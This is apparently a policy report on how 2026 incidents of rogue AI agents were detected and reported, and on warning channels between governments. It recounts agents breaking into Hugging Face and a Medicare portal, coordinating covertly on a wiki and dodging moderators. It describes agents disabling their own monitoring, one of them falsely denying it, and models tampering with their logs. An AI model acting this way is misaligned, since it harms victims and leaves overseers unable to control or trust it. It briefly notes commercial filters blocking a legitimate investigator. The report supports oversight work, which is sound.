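A third alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to discover the intrusion the next day, a week after it had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. A test of hacking skill produces alarming activity, so staff had some reason to treat the first alert as routine. The response to the second is harder to excuse, because agents had by then taken over a system that nobody had given them. OpenAI admits that its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

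The volume of data is another obstacle. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI found its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) puts the data under review at roughly 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. People can read very little of that, so software has to search the rest, and it may miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

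An agent can also switch off the monitoring. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. In one, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other, an agent removed a monitor while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents had read routine coding instructions as permission, so the cases don't show a plan to escape scrutiny. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation. A warning system that relied on those alerts would not have received them.

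Outsiders can examine a developer's logs only as far as the developer allows. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to analyse the Hugging Face intrusion, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That window left out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. It also left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

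### Victims, cloud operators and government testers

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to software that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

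It first tried commercial models for this work, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A fusion centre that analysed intrusions would face the same filters and need either special access or its own model.

Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it. It suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model with none. In fact, OpenAI had been testing the agents, and most of the activity came from a research model it had never released. Even a victim with unusual expertise in AI could not tell from its own records that this was misaligned activity rather than a crime.

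Most victims have noticed much less. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's inquiry will examine why government systems failed to detect the Medicare breach. In India, the national computer emergency team, CERT-In, announced on 15 October that AI agents had reached the live systems of several organisations. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that none of the organisations had detected this themselves and that the developers had found every case. However, CERT-In was working from developers' voluntary disclosures, so its list would have left out any intrusion that a victim noticed and a developer missed.

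Victims miss these intrusions partly because an agent with a valid password looks like an employee. When they do notice, they may struggle to tell who sent the agent. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, covers a breach that Spain's data protection agency is investigating as the work of an AI agent. On 30 October Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, disclosed that an external actor had used what it called "offensive agentic techniques" to get into its internal systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*). If that is right, the incident was deliberate misuse rather than misaligned activity.

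Cloud operators are in a good position to see an agent gathering resources, since it has to rent or steal computing time from someone. They mostly see accounts and traffic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a customer's account on one outside service for storage and a customer's application on another as a relay. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own investigation identified these third parties. To the services, this may have looked like ordinary customer activity.

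Government evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), test advanced models that nobody else outside the company sees, with the safety filters off. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models went onto the public internet during tests by AISI and other outside evaluators. AISI had turned on internet access to measure what the model could do in conditions close to a real attack. A government can therefore cause an incident as well as observe one, and would then have its own reasons to delay reporting it. Evaluators also depend on developers to submit models. OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so a test before release would probably never have covered it.

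### What outsiders can find in the open

In *Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026, three weeks before that intrusion, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues studied whether outsiders could detect loss of control from public information. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners in fields ranging from AI security to nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. They then described two kinds of AI agent the way security analysts describe a human attacker: one that escapes its original environment and acquires resources, and one that an organisation deploys legitimately but that goes beyond what anyone intended.

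They consider the second version more urgent because today's AI systems already have the capabilities it requires. In their example, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services received a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It decided to delete and rebuild the whole live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

The study lists 12 kinds of trace and rates each for how feasible it is to collect and how much it would reveal. Seven of them show the range:

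| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Published conversations in which a model manipulates or disobeys its user | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Traffic to the providers that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide the real scope of an agent's actions | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies spreading between machines | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
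| Entries in public incident databases | High | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

The interviewees had most confidence in watching traffic to model providers. Only a few cloud companies can run the most advanced models, so an agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of these companies at every step of its reasoning. Bollinger and colleagues call this the "inference chokepoint" and say that outsiders can monitor it without special access. But they also compare this monitoring to signals intelligence and say that cloud providers and model vendors are the companies that can see the traces. An independent group probably could not watch this traffic without their help. This monitoring also does not cover agents that run on open-weight models. For example, once Hugging Face had switched to GLM-5.2, its analysis ran entirely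 on its own machines.

The study concludes that open sources can reveal oddities and help make the case for access to private records, but they cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. It still recommends starting the work now, through an international monitoring network that is independent of developers and has funding from outside the industry. It also warns that nobody had validated its methods on a real case, because none had been confirmed.

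Reuters reported that researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a public German website for programmers. The agents had been using it as a message board. The site's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June, but the researchers found them only in late August, while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents.

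Others then joined the search. By 9 September researchers had identified at least 12 more websites, according to Fortune (2026). *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that a volunteer group called Swarmchasers counted at least 14, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most finds were a handful of posts, and much of the evidence had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually couldn't tell which company was running them. This limit fits the study's view of open sources as a supplement. Still, Von Arx and her fellow researchers had used public pages to find a swarm of agents that its developer had not disclosed.

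Public incident databases did less well. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that builds entries from news reports with AI-generated summaries. It logged the wiki case twice. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024. An analyst who relied on these entries would count two incidents and date both years too early.

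### Compared with a seismic wave or a virus

The CTBTO can record an explosion in China from a station in Kazakhstan, and China cannot stop the wave from arriving. Governments have no equivalent for AI. They can watch public websites and their own networks, but most of the useful evidence is on computers owned by developers and cloud companies. Viruses are an intermediate case. A government can withhold its samples, but the virus soon crosses the border, and any competent laboratory can then identify it.

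An agent's behaviour can change because somebody is measuring it, unlike the wave from a nuclear test, though a state can muffle the test itself. Fortune reports that when DseWiki's moderators started deleting pages, one agent posted a way for the others to find a backup page. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs. Investigators therefore can't treat an absence of traces as proof that nothing happened.

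Openly released models widen the gap. Hugging Face was glad to use one partly because no data left its own network. The same privacy would hide the activity of a criminal, or of a small company that had given an agent too much freedom and never checked on it. The model's developer would have no logs, so the main places to look for evidence would be victims and public websites.

Telling an AI from a person is also harder than telling an explosion from an earthquake. Seismologists can tell those two apart by the mix of waves, but an AI agent types the same commands as a human intruder. Hugging Face recognised an agent system by its many thousands of actions across numerous temporary environments. A slower agent might not stand out, and a human attacker can also automate much of their work.

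Digital records can match exactly, so two companies that hold the same password and the same server name hardly need a statistical test to link their records. Seismologists, by contrast, have to infer that signals at different stations came from one event. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

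Records also last as long as someone keeps them. The radioactive xenon from a nuclear test is gone within months, but in September 2026 OpenAI could still describe an incident from October 2025. Requiring developers to keep agents' logs for a few years would take up storage and reduce privacy somewhat, but it would let investigators return to old events when they learn what to look for.

### How long the 2026 cases took to surface

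The dates below for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's report and the victim's disclosure. The dates for the Medicare breach come mostly from emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament, which Information Age sets out in order. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | Event | First noticed | Linked to the developer | Victim or government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
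| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Under way by June | June, by the site's moderators | Late August by researchers, probably earlier by OpenAI | EU regulators, by 7 September | By 4 September |
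| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | — | — | — | 30 July |
| Google test | May | — | — | — | September |
| Agents at Indian organisations | — | By the developers | By the developers | By 15 October | 15 October |
| OpenAI agents that weakened monitoring | 3 and 6 October | By OpenAI | At once | No outside victim | 20 October |
| Autonomous agent at Perplexity | — | By Perplexity | — | — | December |

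The Medicare breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time, 83 days before the notice on 10 September. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. Press reports mention 84 days, which is the count from 18 June, the date in the United States when the breach took place.

It then emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff read the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which would be an obvious member of any international warning network, heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. A minister's adviser had asked that afternoon whether anyone had told the institute.

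Other developers have been slow too. Anthropic's three intrusions occurred during tests that went back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency, and Google took until September to confirm the incident from its May test. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also disclosed cases months late. On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, including one from October 2025 that was about eleven months old. OpenAI disclosed the two monitoring cases of October 2026 within 17 days, but these were embarrassing cases with no outside victim, so they are weak evidence that it has become quicker.

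The German wiki is the hardest case to date. Its agents stopped abruptly after visitors from web addresses tied to OpenAI viewed the site. The researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI staff had found the activity and shut it down. If they are right, OpenAI knew before the public did and kept quiet. *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had submitted an incident report to EU regulators.

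### Where pooling would have saved time

The Hugging Face case is good evidence for pooling information. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies were in touch for three days before either knew that OpenAI's own agents were behind the intrusion. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI could have given a fusion centre the names of the servers its agents had taken over. If Hugging Face had also sent the addresses it found, a computer might have matched the two lists by 16 July, four days before the companies made the connection.

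Those four days mattered because OpenAI's tests were still running, and on 19 July agents gained much wider control of the company's own systems. They made no difference to Hugging Face, where the intrusion was already over. OpenAI would have prevented far more by stopping the tests on 27 June or 5 July, when it had all the evidence it needed and no other organisation had any. A fusion centre could have helped then only if its analysts had taken the alerts more seriously than OpenAI's staff did.

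Pooling information might have saved two months in the wiki case. The moderators had thousands of strange edits, and OpenAI had logs that would have explained them. The moderators probably took the edits for spam, and volunteer moderators have nowhere obvious to report such activity. But if OpenAI did know in June, it chose not to tell the public, and it might not have told a voluntary centre either.

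Pooling would have done less for Australia. For the first 54 days nobody had noticed anything, so there was no report to share. The one possible exception was the agent's failed attempt at another Australian health agency before it turned to Medicare. Software that compared the two agencies' logs might have linked that attempt to the odd request at Medicare, but it would also have produced many false alarms, since strangers' programs probe government websites all day. The next 29 days depended on OpenAI, and the nine after that on how Australia's agencies passed on the news.

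By 26 September OpenAI had sent notices to more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Each organisation learned about its own case. A shared centre that received all the notices could have told governments how many countries the agents had reached and which kinds of organisation they tended to enter. OpenAI would have learned little from it, but governments otherwise had to piece together the extent of the problem from press reports.

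The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports the most recent case, in which Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for its cloud passwords. Related attacks reportedly obtained such passwords at two other companies. If Perplexity noticed first, an immediate warning with the agent's addresses might have protected the other two, whoever was behind the attacks.

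Pooling evidence saves time when different organisations hold different pieces of it. In the cases involving Medicare and the Indian organisations, the developers responsible held nearly all the evidence, and the delay came from how long they took to examine it and report what they found. The premise that states together can see what none of them sees alone is therefore only partly true of AI. Even if all governments had combined their evidence, they would have seen little of these two cases until the developers reported them.

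### The cases that stay hidden

The known incidents are a poor sample of what AI agents do. Most arose in training or testing, including all six that OpenAI published in September (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). Developers often turn safeguards off for these tests, which makes misbehaviour more likely. OpenAI says its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the cybersecurity test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. The company measured this itself, on a single test, but it is plausible that these additions reduce attacks. Agents in ordinary use may break out far less often than the 2026 cases suggest.

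Developers record their tests in great detail, but few organisations keep comparable logs of the agents they use. An agent that broke out in ordinary use would therefore be more likely to go unnoticed than one that broke out during a test.

The published delays are also probably shorter than the true ones. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a count by Manifold Security, which sells AI security, of 59 public incidents in which an agent did harm that its operator had not intended. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. But the count stopped on 30 October, so it could include an incident that began on 1 September only if someone disclosed it within 59 days. It therefore omits recent incidents with slower disclosures, along with any that nobody has disclosed. Only 12 per cent of the disclosures named the exact model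 and version, without which an analyst cannot easily tell whether two incidents have the same cause.

All the well-documented cases had something that made discovery easier. Hugging Face had AI specialists on its staff, the wiki agents wrote on a public page, and OpenAI had kept the logs that revealed the Medicare breach. A small firm might run an agent on a downloaded model and keep no logs. If that agent used a valid password to get into another small firm's systems, quite possibly nobody would ever find out.

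## Channels for warning other governments of AI incidents

By 12 August 2026 OpenAI knew that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but it told nobody in Australia for another 29 days. Warning other governments of such an incident normally takes two reports, one from the company to a government, usually its own, and one from that government to the others. Laws in a few places now require the first report, but almost nothing requires the second.

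### What companies must report

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since 1 January 2026. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals or alters a model's weights, and this leads to actual harm, such as death or injury.
- A catastrophe occurs, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
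- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

New York's RAISE Act has a very similar list but a much shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

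| Rules | Deadline | Recipient | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
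| China's cybersecurity incident rules | 1 to 4 hours for most network operators | Sector regulators, police or the local internet regulator | Since November 2025 |
| US federal law | None | None | No law in force |

The AI Act also has reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but the EU has postponed its requirements for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

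These laws would have done little to help Australia with the Medicare breach. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so SB 53 probably did not cover it unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI. If all these laws had been in force and covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 15 August, to Brussels by 17 August and to California by 27 August. All three deadlines fall before 10 September, when OpenAI emailed Australia, but none of the reports would have been addressed to Australia. SB 53 lets California's officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments.

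The EU's AI Office is an exception, since it receives reports on behalf of 27 countries and can alert their national authorities. OpenAI's report about the German programming wiki went to EU regulators. However, the AI Office is also a regulator and can fine the companies that report to it.

The US government has no equivalent. An executive order of 2023 required developers to send it some safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that two Commerce Department bodies could plausibly collect incident reports, and that neither has the authority to demand them. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, and the other is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would set up a compulsory evaluation programme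 at the Energy Department, but Congress has not passed it. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to act before 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

China's deadlines are the shortest, but its rules mainly cover the operator of the network where the incident happened. A Chinese hospital that finds an agent in its systems may have to report it within hours, while a Chinese developer whose agent has entered a hospital abroad has no equally clear duty to report it.

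### When to tell other governments

A government that does receive a report has to decide whether other governments need to know. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for this, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does the law exclude this kind of incident, for example because it was military?
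3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 on a five-level scale of severity?
6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
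7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert", which means they should at least share information, and "discard", which means no international response is necessary. A yes to the third question leads straight to escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm. This follows the smallpox rule in the International Health Regulations.

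Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | A Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted for AI models to train on |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
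| Discard | An alleged plot to use ricin, with no confirmed role for AI; reported Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on incidents with a clear beginning, severe harm and an obvious role for AI. The deepfakes were harder to assess because each image did limited harm, though Grok users produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak. They reached the threshold only because the fourth criterion groups related events.

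Even so, the scoring was not entirely consistent. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were both escalated on severity, although neither reached level 4 in any category of harm and the method has no rule for adding up categories. Someone must have used their own judgement to escalate them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided some cases differently. They also designed the criteria themselves, so an independent team should repeat the test.

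It also provides little evidence about misaligned AI activity. The only loss-of-control case among the ten was the coding agent that attacked the maintainer. The case received an alert rather than an escalation, and nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

The third criterion might have made a large difference in July 2026, though. On 5 July, OpenAI staff found that the agents had taken over an internal service. This arguably counts as losing control, so an alert to other governments could have gone out that day, before the intrusion at Hugging Face. SB 53 would have required a report only if someone had been hurt or the agents' deception had met the law's fourth test. But OpenAI's staff would still have had to apply the third criterion, and they had misjudged the same evidence.

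Gomez and colleagues criticise the existing laws on similar grounds. A developer may see someone copy its weights but be unable to learn what the thief does with them, so a law that requires confirmed harm may never trigger a report. They found that deception of the developer was the only trigger in SB 53 that did not require harm. The EU's code of practice partly closes this gap by covering cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights and a model copying its own weights out.

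SB 53 and the AI Act also treat each incident separately, so a hundred small break-ins by copies of one model could stay below every threshold. EU financial rules handle this better by requiring banks to count computer failures with the same root cause together. Their thresholds are also easier to check, and include disruption to more than 100,000 clients, effects in at least two member states and costs above €100,000. The AI Act requires developers to recognise an infringement of fundamental rights, which few engineers could do during an emergency.

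Grouping incidents requires data from several developers, and sometimes from outside the industry. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) point out that intelligence services and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems.

### Two designs for a clearing house

A government could collect reports from all its AI developers in one place. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for doing this in the United States, developed after interviews with 66 experts. The plan covers dangerous abilities, such as a model's skill at designing pathogens, attacking computer networks or evading human control, rather than incidents.

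The plan borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers who discover a software flaw tell the maker privately so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. *Finders*, such as developers, outside testers and government evaluators, send evidence to a *coordinator*, preferably a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and forwards the important ones to *defenders*, who can act on them. The lead defender would be the US cybersecurity agency CISA for a cyber threat, but might be the developer for a loss of control.

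O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the White House, while the developer tightens its security. Government agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in power grids and other systems. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but the attack has minimal effect.

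The example works because the hostile state doesn't find out in time, so such a clearing house would have a strong reason not to share its best information with rivals. It could still share reports of misaligned activity, which help a rival much less, but it would need separate rules for them. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that vague definitions can lead frightened companies to report everything, which would overwhelm the coordinator.

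Mehta's plan, published in July 2026, keeps the finders, coordinator and defenders but applies them to models that developers use internally. This choice looks better after the summer's incidents, most of which involved models in training or testing. Each country would have its own coordinator, and the coordinators would share a reporting form and recognise one another's work. Mehta borrows this arrangement from banking, where an international committee in Basel sets standards and national supervisors apply them.

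The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see. For example, if the same trick for defeating safety training works on models from two developers within a set period, that would trigger a signal. Bank supervisors do something similar when they check whether many banks hold the same risky assets.

The second layer of the plan borrows from the rule that banks with riskier loans must hold more capital. Developers with riskier models would face stricter controls, such as more outside testing or tighter limits on internet access. Mehta measures the potential damage from a misaligned model as

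*E* = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the computing power that went into the model, adjusted for efficiency. *A* is how independently the model can act and *R* is how many users and other systems it can affect, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose *C* is 100 and *A* is 0.8. In a closed test environment with *R* at 0.05, the score is 4. If the developer then connects the model to its customers' systems and *R* rises to 0.6, the score increases to 48, and the controls tighten.

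A weakness of this formula is that the score depends heavily on how well the developer thinks it has contained the model. OpenAI's agents were in a test environment before they got into Hugging Face, so they would have had a low *R* until they broke out. Mehta sets a minimum *R* for the most capable models, which addresses only part of the problem.

A second measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults. It gives more weight to independent testers and to those with full access. A thousand hours by independent testers who can only send the model questions count as 200, because Mehta's provisional weight for that kind of access is 0.2. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Low scores on either measure would mean stricter controls.

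Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in some respects. Nobody can audit a model's capability the way accountants audit a bank's balance sheet. AI can also change within weeks, and no central bank can rescue the system after a failure. Companies may game their scores, as banks have. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, so its early data would come from the companies most willing to report. A government could also turn the coordinator against developers it dislikes, so Mehta proposes legal limits on the use of the reports.

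### Institutes and a common form

Governments already have two multilateral arrangements that could help, but neither sends warnings. The first is a network of national AI institutes, founded in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The institutes compare testing methods and have run joint tests of models, which makes them better at observing models. Their staff also know one another, which would help in an emergency. But China does not belong to the network, and members have no duty to report incidents to it. Australia's institute, a founding member, heard late about the Medicare breach.

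The second is the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025. It is a standard form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory, covering matters such as what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. Two countries that used the form could compare their incidents without first agreeing on what each field meant. But the framework doesn't collect data or include an emergency line, and the OECD can't require governments or companies to fill in the form.

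### The US-China incident channel

The most important new channel would connect only the United States and China. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two countries would hold official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a notification system on 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The system would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

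Both governments announced the channel a few days later, after Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their statements, which are almost identical. The American statement sets up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese statement says "AI incidents", and neither defines "incident".

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the US and China would alert each other directly to serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would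 staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The Shenzhen summit on 19 November did not settle these questions. China's official account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Back in Washington, Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has since announced that the incident channel is working.

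The threshold for issuing a warning matters more than the channel's name. In an earlier VOA report, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the victims of the 2026 intrusions had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have covered many of the incidents, and Chan's few, if any.

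*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is the most detailed plan for such a channel. They wrote it after the Beijing summit but before the September announcement. They propose a narrow, voluntary channel for sharing technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, stolen models and misuse by criminals or terrorists. The channel would not handle accusations, intelligence or arguments about regulation.

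Karson and Koh argue that existing hotlines would be inadequate. The military line between the United States and China needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and the people who answer may know little about AI. China has also left hotlines unanswered when relations were bad, as it did after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Karson and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run the channel, because military contacts are usually among the first to be cut off in a dispute. Regular exchanges between emergencies would keep the channel in use.

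The State Department could lead for the United States, with technical staff from CAISI. It already runs a centre that exchanges notices about nuclear weapons with other countries, so it has some experience of this kind of work. The foreign ministry could lead for China, with help from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI there.

Karson and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state from their plan, but a runaway agent and a state's hackers can look the same in the first hours of an incident. Officials who waited to be sure could miss the time when a warning would be most useful. The channel would work better if a government could send an uncertain report and withdraw it later. Karson and Koh also define an incident as one that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face intrusion might not meet that definition, although governments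 could still mention it in their routine exchanges.

The channel would need no shared building, unlike the failed US-Russian missile-warning centre. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues in The Straits Times that the United States and China can set up a notification system without first trusting each other, because both are vulnerable. But trust still affects whether they use it. Less than two weeks before proposing the system, the United States accused six Chinese AI companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models.

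### Can governments share what companies need not report?

Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin object that governments cannot share information about incidents that companies don't have to report. Suppose an American company discovers that its agent has broken into a hospital in Chengdu but tells no one, so Washington doesn't know to send a warning. Chinese investigators then trace the agent to an American server. They might have accepted that Washington didn't know if there were no warning channel, but since one exists, they may think Washington chose not to use it. A channel could therefore increase suspicion if companies have no duty to report incidents.

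Triolo agrees that the two governments first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then set a joint threshold for telling each other about them. The International Health Regulations depend on national reporting in the same way.

Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is poor in both countries and that this could cause confusion. They reply that a channel takes time to build and that waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long. Building the channel and the reporting systems at the same time makes sense, but it would not help with an incident next month.

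Governments can also learn of an incident from sources other than the developer. Victims, national cyber teams and government testers may find evidence before the developer says anything. China could also use the channel to ask, for example, whether a certain server belongs to an American company. The US government could then ask the developers, many of which already work with CAISI. Hugging Face and OpenAI found their connection in much the same way, by comparing stolen passwords. An American company could refuse to answer, but refusing a direct question from its own government is harder than not volunteering the information.

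Companies also report some incidents voluntarily, and India's list of affected organisations came from such disclosures. But companies have the most reason to hide their worst cases, much as governments do with outbreaks, so voluntary reports are least reliable for the most serious incidents.

Lee and Hedlin are right that the channel could carry little information today, but their objection is less convincing as a reason not to open one, especially if both governments say publicly that the absence of a warning does not mean nothing has happened. A short federal law could remove much of the problem on the American side if it required developers to tell CAISI promptly whenever one of their agents enters a foreign system without permission, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

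### Where each channel fits in the warning chain

| Channel or proposal | What it pools | Steps of the chain it serves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | One state's reports from developers | Transmit, from company to state government | SB 53 in force; RAISE from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers' reports for 27 countries | Transmit and, within the EU, combine and judge | In force |
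| Network of AI institutes | Contacts and testing methods | Observe | Active |
| OECD framework | A common format for data | Would help to transmit and combine | Published, voluntary |
| US-China channel | Alarms between two governments | Transmit | Announced, not known to be working |
| O'Brien and colleagues' clearing house | One country's evidence about dangerous abilities | Transmit, combine and judge; defenders then act | Proposal |
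| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Nothing; they are a test for sorting incidents | Judge | Proposal |
| Mehta's two-layer scheme | National data in a shared format | Combine and judge, in each country | Proposal |
| Karson and Koh's notification channel | Technical facts and contacts | Transmit | Proposal |

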